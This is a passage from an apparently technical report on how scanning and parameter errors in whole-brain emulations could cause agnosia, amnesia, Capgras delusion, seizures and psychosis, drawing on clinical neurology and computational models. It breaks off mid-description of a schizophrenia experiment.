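Agnosia is a failure to recognise things in someone whose basic senses work. Some people with visual agnosia can copy a drawing of an anchor accurately without knowing what it shows. Others see lines and colours but cannot assemble them into a shape they could copy. People with prosopagnosia have difficulty recognising faces and may rely on voices or clothes to identify relatives. An emulation with poor wiring in the visual areas of the temporal lobe might have similar trouble. Its testers would first have to rule out a fault in the images they were feeding it.

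People with neglect ignore one side of the world, usually the left after damage to the right hemisphere. They may eat only the food on the right half of the plate, often without realising that anything is wrong. Neglect can also affect imagination. In *Unilateral Neglect of Representational Space*, Bisiach and Luzzatti (1978) asked two patients to picture the cathedral square in Milan. The patients mainly described the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they described the buildings they had just left out. Asking an emulation to describe a familiar place from memory could help distinguish neglect from missing visual input, because losing simulated input from one side should not erase half of a remembered square.

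These syndromes are well established in patients. Applying them to emulations is an inference, and it is most reliable if the errors are concentrated in one region. Errors spread over the whole brain might produce mild symptoms of many syndromes at once, which would look more like delirium or dementia than a stroke.

### Memories lost in the scan

Severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain stops people from forming new memories. It often also causes retrograde amnesia, the loss of older memories, which tends to affect recent years more than childhood. Linssen and Koene suggest that missed synapses could have the same effect in an emulation. They also note that it is difficult to decide how much computing to use for reconstruction, because longer runs bring diminishing gains in accuracy.

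A modest improvement in scanning could save many memories at one miss rate and hardly any at another, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a neuron needs at least 40 of 50 particular inputs to help recall a memory. If the scan misses each synapse independently with a probability of 10%, the neuron still gets enough inputs in about 99% of cases. With 20% missing, it gets enough in 58% of cases, and with 30% missing, in only 8%. Real memories involve many neurons that can help reactivate each other, so the decline may start at a higher miss rate.

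The pattern of loss would probably differ from that of ordinary amnesia. Synapses missed at random are unlikely to belong mainly to recent memories, so the emulation might lose a few facts from every period of its life. If the software tends to miss weak synapses, the emulation might lose whatever the original remembered only faintly. It could also fill a gap with a plausible story, as some patients with amnesia do. Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation's recall of specific personal memories. The team would need to record these memories with the original beforehand so that it could check the emulation's answers, which might be confident but wrong.

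### Capgras delusion and its critics

People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Ellis and Young (1990), in *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications*, attributed the delusion to a kind of disconnection in which the patient still recognises his wife's face but lacks the usual emotional response. In their account, he explains the mismatch by believing she is an impostor. Later recordings of skin conductance, which rises with sweating and emotion, supported this explanation. Unlike most people, the patients tested did not react more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers' faces.

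A missing emotional response to familiar faces does not seem to be enough to make people believe their relatives are impostors. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (1995), Tranel, Damasio and Damasio described patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes who recognised familiar faces without the normal skin response but did not have this belief. Many researchers therefore propose that the delusion also requires an impaired ability to reject implausible ideas, which they often attribute to damage in the right frontal lobe.

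One small stroke is unlikely to cause both faults, but an emulation with errors throughout its wiring could easily have both. The emulation might also have better reasons for suspicion than a patient, because a simulated image of a relative may really look wrong. A team should compare the emulation's reactions to faces, voices and strangers before diagnosing a delusion.

### Connections that should not exist

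A merge error can create millions of false routes between neurons. If the software treats two neurons with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs each as one cell, the combined cell has 100 million possible routes from an input to an output, and half of them lead from one neuron's inputs to the other's targets. A merged cell with two cell bodies is fairly easy to spot, but a neuron that has acquired a stray piece of another cell's axon is harder to notice because it may look like a normal neuron with one extra branch.

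The closest clinical examples of misrouted wiring come from outside the brain. After an injury to the facial nerve, some fibres regrow to the wrong muscles, so an eye closes whenever the person smiles. Other misrouted fibres can make a person shed tears while eating. In both cases, a working signal reaches the wrong target. An emulation with merged pathways might likewise move the wrong muscle or feel a touch in the wrong place.

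Some researchers have also suggested that extra connections cause synaesthesia, in which a letter may evoke a colour or a sound may evoke a taste. Others attribute it to weak inhibition of connections that everyone has. People with synaesthesia have usually had it since childhood and seldom find it distressing, so they are a poor guide to what an adult mind would experience if false connections appeared all at once. Extra excitatory connections might also contribute to seizures.

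This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about missing connections. Strokes destroy tissue but do not join random neurons, so no common neurological disease resembles a brain full of merge errors. Until someone tests false connections systematically in models, it is safer to assume that a merge does more harm than a split of the same size, because it sends wrong signals as well as losing right ones.

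### Damaging a model on purpose

Researchers can damage a model in ways they could not damage a person, and compare the results with patients. In *Lichtheim 2*, Ueno, Saito and colleagues (2011) built an artificial neural network with two routes between hearing and speech, based on human brain anatomy. They trained it to repeat, understand and produce Japanese words, then weakened chosen parts by removing connections and adding noise. Damage to the upper (dorsal) route made repetition much worse than comprehension, as in conduction aphasia. Damage to the part representing the front of the temporal lobe mainly impaired the processing of meaning, as in semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects.

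The team also let the damaged network continue learning, and the lower (ventral) route took over some of the work of repetition. An emulation without plasticity could not recover in this way. The network shows that damage to a pathway can reproduce a pattern of symptoms, but because it was tiny compared with a brain, it does not show how much damage a real pathway can take.

In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain* (2009), Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues used brain scans of five people to build a network of 998 small regions covering the whole cortex. They simulated activity in each region, then deleted patches of neighbouring regions. The deletions changed how activity in distant areas rose and fell together, often in both hemispheres. Deleting patches along the midline and near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes had large, widespread effects, while deleting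 patches in the primary sensory and motor areas had more local ones. The model does not simulate behaviour, so a change in its activity does not translate directly into a symptom.

Shiu and colleagues used their whole-brain fly model to test the effects of silencing individual neurons. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, silenced other neurons one at a time, and checked whether the signal still reached a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. They used the results to predict which neurons are necessary for the start of feeding, and experiments in living flies supported many of the predictions. This is good evidence that deleting a neuron from a wiring-based model can have the same effect as silencing it in a living fly. But these were complete deletions of single neurons in a short pathway, and reconstruction errors would remove parts of many neurons at once.

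In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a much larger simulation, with as many neurons as a human brain. According to Asimov Press, the team gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons reports that the simulated activity still correlated moderately with brain scans of the person the model was based on. No one would expect his memories to survive in such a model, so a moderate match with a brain scan is not evidence that the detailed wiring is right.

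### Effects far from the damage

A symptom may come from a healthy region that has lost its input, which neurologists call diaschisis. After a stroke in one side of the cerebrum, for example, activity often falls in the opposite side of the cerebellum, although the tissue there is intact. In patients, some of these remote effects fade as the brain adapts. In an emulation without plasticity they would persist, and a team that looked for errors only in the underactive region might find none.

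Lesion network mapping is an attempt to trace such effects. Researchers take the sites of damage in patients who share a symptom and look up which regions are normally active together with those sites in about 1,000 healthy people. Regions linked to most of the sites form the symptom's supposed network. Darby and Fox (2017), in *Reply*, used this method to link damage that causes Capgras and related delusions to the right frontal cortex and the left retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain involved in familiarity. The link to two regions fits the idea of two separate faults.

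Lesion network mapping has been in serious dispute since January 2026. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) noticed that published maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia, Capgras delusion and other conditions looked much alike. They explained this algebraically. A map's value for a region is essentially the sum of that region's connection strengths, measured in healthy people, to all the damaged regions. As lesions from more places enter the sum, it approaches the region's total connectivity, which is the same for every disorder. In several cases, moving the lesions to random places gave maps that correlated at 0.73 to 0.95 with the originals.

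*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, published in The Transmitter, reports that more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials rely on lesion network mapping. Luca Cocchi, one of the method's critics, called it "probably not salvageable". Its developers replied that they already knew the maps for different conditions overlapped, and corrected for this by comparing each condition with others. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their data and concluded that their maps are specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel does not accept that extra tests can repair a method that derives every map from the same set of healthy brains.

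In an earlier dispute, a 2020 study found that lesion network mapping predicted stroke patients' difficulties poorly, but Cohen, Ferguson and Fox (2021) disagreed in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization*.

The best evidence for a middle position comes from a May 2026 preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, preserving their sizes and shapes, and kept only links stronger than chance would produce. Links to the visual cortex passed this test for visual deficits, as did links to the hippocampus for amnesia. No links passed for migraine, though with only 11 lesions the test may have been too weak to find a real network. None passed for artificial or mixed lesions either, as a sound method should show. Capgras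 delusion was not among the ten conditions in the dataset, so its map still needs an equally strict test.

The critics seem right that an uncorrected map reveals little about a particular symptom, but they haven't shown that the maps contain no specific information. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 across 102 published maps, which allows for considerable differences among them. For now, a team should not use a published map alone to decide which part of an emulation to repair.

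Lesion network mapping uses average connections from healthy people because researchers rarely know a patient's own wiring in detail. A team with an emulation would have the emulation's own connectome, errors included, and could also test a suspect pathway more directly by restoring it in a copy and checking whether activity elsewhere returns to the original's range. As with error budgets, the team should try this on an isolated circuit first.

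## Miscalibrated neurons and seizures

An emulation with a perfect connectome could still have seizures, because a wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next. A seizure is a spell of excessive or abnormally synchronised firing. Whether a network has one depends largely on its excitation-inhibition balance, the relation between inputs that make neurons fire and inputs that stop them. Cortical neurons excite each other in loops. If the emulation's parameters make those loops slightly too strong, or inhibition slightly too weak, activity can grow until most of the network is firing. Errors in the other direction can leave it silent.

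### What a scan leaves out

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) points out that even for a small circuit with known cell types and wiring, modellers lack the strength and timing of the connections and the rules by which dendrites combine their inputs. Recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex, cited in *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, cast doubt on estimating a connection's strength from the number or size of its synapses. The responses varied 20-fold in size but depended only weakly on the number of synapses or their position. Simulations suggested that the main cause of the variation was release probability, the chance that a synapse releases its transmitter when a spike arrives, which an image of dead tissue doesn't show directly.

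Modellers can also misuse what the image does show. Many excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs joined to the dendrite by a thin neck. According to *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite*, neck length affects the signal at the cell body more than head width does. Modellers who estimated synaptic strength from head size alone would therefore get many synapses wrong.

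Modellers sometimes even have to guess whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. In fly models, software predicts each neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) mostly keeps the signs (excitatory or inhibitory) that Shiu and colleagues used in their fly model, but reverses them for 44 neurons in the smell system. The new model fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu's model, partly reproduced 3 and failed to reproduce 2, although both models use the same fly's wiring. Signs should be easier to determine in mammals, where excitatory and inhibitory synapses usually look different under an electron microscope.

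The fly models also provide some reassurance. Shiu and colleagues' model had a single free parameter for synaptic strength, and *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) notes that their results were robust to changing this parameter by 30%. But most neurons in the model are silent most of the time. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), about 20 input neurons drove a version with no background activity. The neurons that responded fired about 30 times a second, but the average across the whole network was only 0.1 times a second. Runaway excitation requires many neurons exciting each other in loops, so a simulation in which few neurons fire hardly tests for it.

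Modellers usually fill the gaps by adjusting parameters by hand until the activity looks right, which *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (2015) describes as unfeasible for models with very many parameters. Tuning by hand can also hide errors, since an overestimate of excitation can cancel an overestimate of inhibition while the model is at rest. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue and labels particular proteins, may eventually reduce the need for this tuning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a promising way to identify the molecules that determine synaptic strength and excitability.

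### When a 2% error matters

A patch of cortex can be treated, very roughly, as one pool of neurons with activity r. The pool receives some input from outside. Its own activity adds excitation of E × r and inhibition of I × r, where E and I are the strengths of the two feedback loops. Activity is steady when r = input + E × r − I × r, which rearranges to:

r = input / (1 − E + I)

The gain is the number by which the pool multiplies its input:

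| Excitation (E) | Inhibition (I) | 1 − E + I | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5.1 (2% higher) | 4.1 | 0 | No steady state |
| 4.9 (2% lower) | 4.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 5.1 (2% higher) | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.53 |

With inhibition of 4.1, the network is extremely sensitive to errors in E. If E is 2% too high, activity grows until something outside the equation stops it, such as neurons' maximum firing rate. If E is 2% too low, the network responds half as strongly as it should. With inhibition of 6.0, the same errors have little effect.

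Mistaking inhibition for excitation is worse than getting its strength wrong, because the mistake both removes inhibition and adds excitation. If the modellers made this mistake with 1% of the inhibition in the sensitive network, the network's gain would rise from 10 to about 56.

### Which kind of network the cortex is

If E is below 1, excitation fades by itself. If E is above 1, only inhibition keeps the network steady, and neuroscientists call the network inhibition-stabilised. Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020), in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, tested for this in mice whose inhibitory neurons were excited by blue light. In an inhibition-stabilised network, the light ends up making these neurons fire less, because they quieten the excitatory neurons that drive them, and the loss of that drive outweighs the effect of the light.

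The mice showed this pattern in visual cortex, where inhibitory firing rose for a few milliseconds and then fell below its starting level. The same paradoxical drop occurred in areas for touch and movement, and it occurred without sensory stimulation. *Inhibitory-stabilization is sufficient for history-dependent computation in a randomly connected attractor network* cites similar results from rat hippocampus and from the visual cortex of cats and ferrets.

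The team's estimates of E had a median of 4.7 and a most common value of 2.5. Both are well above 1, so the cortex would be unstable without inhibition. But Sanzeni and colleagues describe the coupling as moderate and the balance as loose, which suggests a network more like the one with I = 6.0 than the one with I = 4.1. A 2% error in average excitation would then probably be harmless. However, this is an average over patches of mouse cortex. A human emulation would have many patches, and a seizure can start in a single one.

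The simple formula also assumes that inhibition acts instantly. If it is slow, excitation grows before inhibition catches up. Inhibition then overshoots, activity collapses, and the cycle starts again when the inhibition wears off. In a model with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations, whose response times are T and S, steady activity requires:

(E − 1) / T < (1 + J) / S

Sanzeni and colleagues calculated that their network would be stable as long as the inhibitory response time was less than 5.3 times the excitatory one, and estimated the actual ratio at 4.4. Slowing inhibition by about a fifth would therefore make activity oscillate, even if every connection had the correct strength. The delay of the light-sensitive protein used in the experiment may have distorted the estimate, and many oscillations are healthy. Still, a scan captures the timing of synapses at least as poorly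 as their strength, so timing errors could be the more serious risk.

Merging different kinds of inhibitory neuron into one could also remove some of the protection. *Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* shows that model circuits with one inhibitory type become more sensitive only by becoming less stable, but that adding a second type can let them increase both at once.

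Drug effects also link weak inhibition to seizures, independently of these models. *Interneuronal modulations as a functional switch for cortical computations* lists bicuculline, picrotoxin and penicillin as drugs that suppress inhibitory transmission and cause acute seizures.

### The same wiring in different states

In *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons* (2000), Nicolas Brunel analysed a network of 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons, each receiving 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory inputs. He varied the external input and g, the strength of an inhibitory synapse relative to an excitatory one. Because each neuron has four times as many excitatory inputs as inhibitory ones, excitation and inhibition balance when g is 4.

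At g = 3, the neurons fired regularly, very fast and nearly in step. At g = 5 with moderate input, each fired irregularly about 38 times a second with no common rhythm, which is closer to the pattern in waking cortex. Stronger inhibition did not always prevent a common rhythm. At g = 4.5 with weak input, the network oscillated about 22 times a second while individual neurons fired only five or six times a second. At g = 6 with strong input, it oscillated about 180 times a second. An inhibition-dominated network could also fall silent if it received too little input. An emulation could therefore have the correct average firing rates and still have the wrong rhythm.

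The Blue Brain Project found a similar switch in a much more detailed model. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), by Markram and colleagues, describes a simulated block of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. At the calcium level common in experiments on brain slices, about 2 millimolar, the neurons fired in synchronised bursts. When the team lowered calcium towards the level in a living brain, the activity became asynchronous. Calcium outside the cells affects how readily synapses release transmitter, and the effect is stronger for some kinds of connection than others.

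*Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* cites a measurement of only 1.2 millimolar calcium in human cerebrospinal fluid. If modellers used synaptic strengths measured in slices without correcting for the difference in calcium, they would introduce a systematic error that doesn't average out and could make synchronised bursts more likely throughout an emulation.

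Large simulations can also become unstable. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation with about 100 trillion synapses and wiring estimated from MRI. It had a stable asynchronous state and an unstable one in which inhibitory neurons no longer tracked the excitatory ones. Nobody knows whether either unstable simulation had anything like a clinical seizure. The models show that changing a few parameters can switch a network between states, but they don't simulate a patient's behaviour or awareness.

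### Dravet syndrome

Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, shows that one wrong channel parameter can cause seizures. Most patients have a mutation in one of their two copies of the gene SCN1A, which leaves them with too little of a sodium channel called Nav1.1. Seizures usually begin in the first year, often during a fever. Later problems include delayed development, difficulty walking and a raised risk of sudden death.

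Sodium channels help neurons fire, but a shortage of this one can cause seizures because many inhibitory neurons rely heavily on it. In *Reduced sodium current in GABAergic interneurons in a mouse model of severe myoclonic epilepsy in infancy* (2006), Yu and colleagues found that the mutation greatly reduced sodium current in inhibitory neurons of the hippocampus but not in excitatory ones. The inhibitory neurons fired less and so restrained the excitatory ones less. Some epilepsy drugs that block sodium channels make Dravet syndrome worse, probably for the same reason.

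A team that saw too much firing in an emulation could make the same mistake by reducing sodium current in every neuron, so it would need to check the inhibitory neurons first.

Dravet syndrome affects a developing brain, whereas an emulated adult would acquire the fault all at once. Mouse experiments suggest that the seizures don't depend only on abnormal development. *Scn1a gene reactivation after symptom onset rescues pathological phenotypes in a mouse model of Dravet syndrome* (Valassina et al., 2022) reported that restoring the gene in mice that already had epilepsy stopped their seizures. If the parameter's current value sustains the seizures, correcting it in an emulation might stop them too.

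A trial in people suggests that changing excitability in one small area can be enough to reduce seizures. elDiarioAR's *Inyectar un virus en el cerebro para frenar las crisis epilépticas* reports that surgeons in Beijing gave three men with epilepsy a gene that lets low doses of the drug clozapine quieten neurons in the hippocampus. Monthly seizures fell from 4.5 to 0.5 in two men and from four to none in the third. One of the three stopped taking clozapine, had two seizures, and had no more after he resumed it. The evidence is weak because the trial had only three patients and no comparison group, and it can't separate the effect of the gene from that of the drug.

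### Modelling a particular patient's seizures

Detailed models of spiking neurons are very hard to fit to an individual, as *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) explains, so clinical researchers use much simpler ones. The Epileptor, which Jirsa and colleagues introduced in *On the nature of seizure dynamics* (2014), uses five variables to describe a brain region, without modeling individual neurons. Two produce fast discharges and two produce slower spikes and waves. The fifth changes very slowly, and a seizure starts or stops when it crosses a threshold.

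The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) connects many Epileptors according to a patient's brain scans. Researchers then estimate how excitable each region must be to reproduce seizures recorded with electrodes inside the patient's brain. The most excitable regions are candidates for surgery. About 50–70% of patients become seizure-free after epilepsy surgery (Avigdor, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants*), so targeting could still improve a lot.

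*Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* reports that the VEP had a precision of about 0.6 in a study of 53 patients, meaning that clinicians agreed with about 60% of the regions it picked. Twenty-five of the patients had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that surgeons had left in place an average of 41% of the regions the VEP picked in patients who still had seizures afterwards, compared with about 3% in those who became seizure-free. This suggests that the model found some areas the surgeons had missed, but the researchers made the comparison after the operations.

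EPINOV, a randomised trial planned for 356 patients at 11 French centres, is a stronger test. Surgeons receive a VEP report for only one group, and the Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes, which helped to develop the method, says the trial will compare seizures one year after surgery. Viktor Jirsa presented "first insights" in December 2025. *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of that session by EBRAINS, the European research network that hosts the software, describes two cases but does not compare the groups. In one case, modelling suggested that a smaller operation could have worked.

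Researchers can also test such methods on simulated patients, where the right answer is known. Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, built 30 artificial patients from the data of 30 real ones. Researchers can simulate recordings from these models and check whether a method finds the regions that the models' builders made excitable. An emulation team could similarly plant a known fault in a small circuit and check whether its tools locate it.

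### Silence, burst suppression and spreading depolarisation

A silent emulation may have too much inhibition, too little background input, or too much excitation. Very strong excitation can keep a neuron's voltage so high that its sodium channels cannot reset and it stops firing, which is called depolarisation block. Adding excitation would make this kind of silence worse, but a team could check for it first by reading the voltages, which are near the resting level in an inhibited neuron and far above it in a blocked one. The simplest spiking models reset automatically after each spike, so they can't develop this block.

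In burst suppression, periods of near silence alternate with bursts of activity, each often lasting several seconds. Doctors see it in patients under deep anaesthesia and in some who are comatose after cardiac arrest. These patients are unconscious as far as anyone can tell. If researchers test an emulation only briefly, they might see only a burst and mistake it for recovery, or see only a gap and conclude that the emulation is dead.

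Spreading depolarisation is a wave in which neurons lose the normal difference in charge across their membranes. It crosses the cortex at a few millimetres a minute, and neurons in its wake stop firing for minutes. In the visual cortex, it probably causes the shimmering patterns and blind patches of migraine aura, and after a stroke it can enlarge the damaged area. Some mutations that make Nav1.1 overactive cause a form of migraine with temporary paralysis on one side of the body, so too much and too little activity in the same channel can produce different diseases.

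Spreading depolarization depends on potassium building up outside the cells, so it could occur only in an emulation that lets ion concentrations change. At 3 millimetres a minute, the wave would travel only half a millimetre in a test run of ten simulated seconds.

### What a seizure is like to have

The experience of a seizure depends mainly on where it occurs and how far it spreads. In a tonic-clonic seizure, which involves both sides of the brain, people lose consciousness and convulse. In an absence seizure, a child may stop speaking for ten seconds and then carry on, unaware of the gap. A focal seizure starts in one area and may leave the person fully aware. Some people feel a rising sensation in the stomach or a false sense of familiarity, and others smell something that isn't there.

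*Epilepsy Surgery in Kazakhstan* reports that 57% of 112 surgical patients had auras, the sensations people notice at the start of a seizure. An aura is itself a small seizure. The figure doesn't apply to epilepsy as a whole, because surgeons mostly operate on people with focal seizures.

An aura can also be terrifying. Seizures involving the amygdala, a region important for fear, can cause sudden dread with no external cause, which doctors sometimes mistake for a panic attack. Some other seizures make people laugh or cry without feeling amused or sad, so behaviour during a seizure is an unreliable guide to what the person feels.

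Focal seizures in the temporal lobe often impair awareness even when much of the cortex isn't seizing. The leading explanation, developed by Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues, is that the seizure disrupts arousal systems deep in the brain, and the rest of the cortex falls into slow waves like those of deep sleep. If an emulation's arousal systems were missing or poorly connected to the temporal lobe, it might stay aware during a focal seizure when a patient would not, and so could experience the seizure for longer. This is an inference, and a faulty arousal system might equally prevent any awareness from the start.

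Some people answer questions during a seizure but remember nothing afterwards, so an emulation that reports a gap in its memory could have been aware during that time.

Psychiatric effects can outlast a seizure. Postictal psychosis, which brings delusions, hallucinations or extreme moods, typically follows a cluster of seizures, after hours or days in which the person seems well. An emulation that seemed normal in an interview soon after a seizure could therefore still develop psychosis if it kept running. *The prevalence of psychosis in epilepsy* (2014), by Clancy and colleagues, estimates that postictal psychosis affects about 2% of people with epilepsy. An imbalance without seizures may also contribute to delusions.

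In non-convulsive status epilepticus, seizures go on for many minutes or hours without convulsions. Patients may be confused, frightened, withdrawn or unresponsive. *Detection of electrographic seizures with continuous EEG monitoring in critically ill patients* (Claassen et al., 2004) reported seizures in 110 of 570 patients, 101 of whom had only non-convulsive ones. Bedside staff would have missed many of these seizures without an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. An emulation without a simulated body cannot convulse, so all its seizures would lack this visible sign.

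### Sandberg's remark

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the emulation roadmap, discussed what evidence would show that an emulated animal wasn't conscious in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. He said a simple case would be electrical activity unlike the real animal's. If the emulation had a counterpart of an epileptic seizure, he said, "we might also conclude there is likely no consciousness", but the model would be getting closer to something worrying.

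Patients usually have no awareness during a generalised seizure, but they may feel fear or confusion before and after it. Focal seizures don't usually remove awareness in the same way. Describing an emulation's activity as "seizure-like" therefore isn't enough to conclude that the emulation feels nothing. A team would have to know which regions were involved and what the other regions were doing.

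The second half seems right, because a model has to reproduce much of a brain's organisation before it can fail as a brain does. But a seizure-like trace doesn't prove that anyone is there to be harmed. Marina Maletic made a similar point about overactive neurons in lab-grown clusters of human brain tissue. "You can't really talk about epilepsy in an organoid," she told Tomorrow's World Today in *Mini, Lab-Grown Brains Help Understand Child Epilepsy*. She considered the activity a correlate of seizures in patients.

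Sandberg's ethical rule leads to more caution than his remark. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy. He explained to Ars Technica that this means treating an emulated animal like the real one unless there is evidence against it. A vet would try to stop a prolonged seizure in a rat without first settling whether the rat was aware. Sandberg also suggested virtual painkillers that leave out pain signals, but these would not prevent seizure-related fear, which can arise without pain.

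### Signs in the recorded activity

Doctors have to infer most seizures from electrodes that reach a small part of the brain. An emulation team could read every simulated neuron, and would do well to watch for these patterns:

| State | What the recording would show | What could mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Focal seizure | Rhythmic firing that begins in one area, changes speed and spreads | Normal activity in the brain-wide average |
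| Generalised seizure | Large synchronised discharges on both sides | Healthy sleep rhythms, which are also synchronised |
| Slow inhibition | A persistent narrow rhythm, with inhibitory firing lagging behind excitatory firing | Normal average firing rates |
| Depolarisation block | No spikes, with voltages stuck well above rest | A display that shows only spikes |
| Burst suppression | Bursts separated by near silence | A recording shorter than one cycle |
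| Spreading depolarisation | A slow voltage shift moving a few millimetres a minute, followed by silence | Filters that remove slow changes |

Markers recorded between seizures are less reliable. One is the fast ripple, a brief oscillation at roughly 250 to 500 cycles a second. *Simulated resections and responsive neurostimulator placement can optimize postoperative seizure outcomes* used fast ripples to plan virtual operations. The plans overlapped more with the real operations in patients who became seizure-free, but with only 14 patients, the difference could have been due to chance. *Integrating data across oscillatory power bands predicts the seizure onset zone* combined the strength of several brain rhythms into a different marker and tested it on 21 patients. Neither marker can yet show that an emulation is safe from seizures.

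A team could also measure how close a circuit is to instability before it has a seizure. In the worked example, if inhibition acts instantly and a lone neuron pool takes 10 milliseconds to respond, a small disturbance fades with a time constant of 10/(1 − E + I) milliseconds. The time constant is 5 milliseconds when I = 6.0 and 100 milliseconds when I = 4.1, and it grows without limit as the steady state disappears. The team could inject a few extra spikes, time the recovery, and compare it with the recovery time in the original brain. It could also briefly stimulate the inhibitory neurons, whose firing should fall if inhibition stabilises the emulated cortex as it does a mouse's. Before changing any parameters, the team should repeat the run with a shorter time step, because long steps can create false synchrony.

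## Small errors in perception and belief, and psychosis

An imbalance of excitation and inhibition that is too small to cause seizures might still change what an emulation perceives and believes. Many researchers suspect that such imbalances contribute to psychosis in people. Psychosis is a state in which someone loses contact with reality, and its main symptoms are hallucinations (perceptions with no outside cause), delusions (false beliefs that persist despite strong evidence against them) and disorganised thinking. Schizophrenia, the best-studied psychotic disorder, also has negative symptoms, such as flat emotions and social withdrawal, and usually impairs memory and attention.

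*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) describes schizophrenia as a state that many different faults can produce. Researchers have found no local brain damage that explains it, and they have implicated nearly every neuromodulator. If so, many different errors might also produce it in an emulation. Each competing theory of psychosis gives a team a different place to look for those errors.

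### Combining expectation with evidence

What people perceive depends partly on what they expect. In a noisy room, a listener can follow a sentence because her brain fills in words that the noise has covered. Bayesian theories treat perception as a combination of sensory evidence with a prior, which is what the brain expects before the signal arrives. Each counts in proportion to its precision, meaning the confidence the brain gives it (formally, the inverse of its variance). If the evidence is s, the prior is p, and their precisions are A and B:

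percept = (A × s + B × p) / (A + B)

Suppose someone in a silent room expects a tone with a loudness of 10 on some scale. The evidence is 0, and anything above 4 seems to her like a real sound.

| Setting | Sensory precision (A) | Prior precision (B) | Share of evidence | Perceived loudness | Precision of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1 | 80% | 2 | 5 |
| Sensory precision too low | 1 | 1 | 50% | 5 | 2 |
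| Prior precision too high | 4 | 4 | 50% | 5 | 8 |

With the correct settings, 80% of the percept comes from the evidence and she hears nothing. If her brain sets sensory precision at 1, the evidence's share falls to 50% and she hears a tone that isn't there. Raising the precision of the prior to 4 instead makes the imaginary tone equally loud. The two errors differ only in the precision of the result, which is the sum of the sensory and prior precisions. It is 2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so she would be unsure of the tone in the first and very sure of it in the second.

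*The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) applied this idea to psychotic symptoms, treating them as false inferences by a brain that misjudges precision. The theory also assumes a hierarchy in which lower levels hold beliefs about concrete features of the surroundings, higher levels hold more abstract beliefs, and each level's expectations feed into the level below (*A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, May 2026). Precision could therefore be wrong at one level and right at the others.

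### Counting the same evidence twice

Jardri and Denève proposed a different error in *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (2013). Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, and they run in both directions between sensory areas and higher ones. A faint sound can therefore raise the expectation of a sound, and that expectation feeds back to the area that detected the sound. Normally, inhibition cancels this returning signal, which contains no new information. If inhibition is too weak, the brain counts the signal again as if it were independent information.

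The brain can confuse sensory evidence with prior knowledge in two ways. In an ascending loop, sensory evidence travels up and returns, and the brain treats it as prior knowledge, so people feel they already expected what they see. In a descending loop, an expectation travels down and returns, and the brain treats it as sensory evidence, so people see what they expect. An emulation could develop either kind of loop if the scan missed inhibitory synapses or the modellers set them too weak.

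Suppose a cue is right 70% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of the cue's answer are 7 to 3. Counting the cue twice squares the odds, giving 49 to 9, or 84% confidence. Counting it three times gives 343 to 27, or 93% confidence, even though the cue is still wrong 30% of the time.

In this example, overcounting doesn't change which answer the person thinks is more likely, so a test that scores only right and wrong answers wouldn't detect it. Overcounting can change her answer when the evidence conflicts with a prior. If she already had good reason to think the other answer was 80% likely, counting the cue once should leave her 63% confident in that answer. Counting it twice would make her 58% confident in the answer the cue supports.

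Jardri and colleagues tested the theory on 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 healthy people. Participants first saw two baskets whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. This preference served as the prior. They then saw the proportions of red and black fish in each lake and judged how likely a red fish was to have come from one lake or the other. Each person did this 240 times with different basket sizes and proportions of fish.

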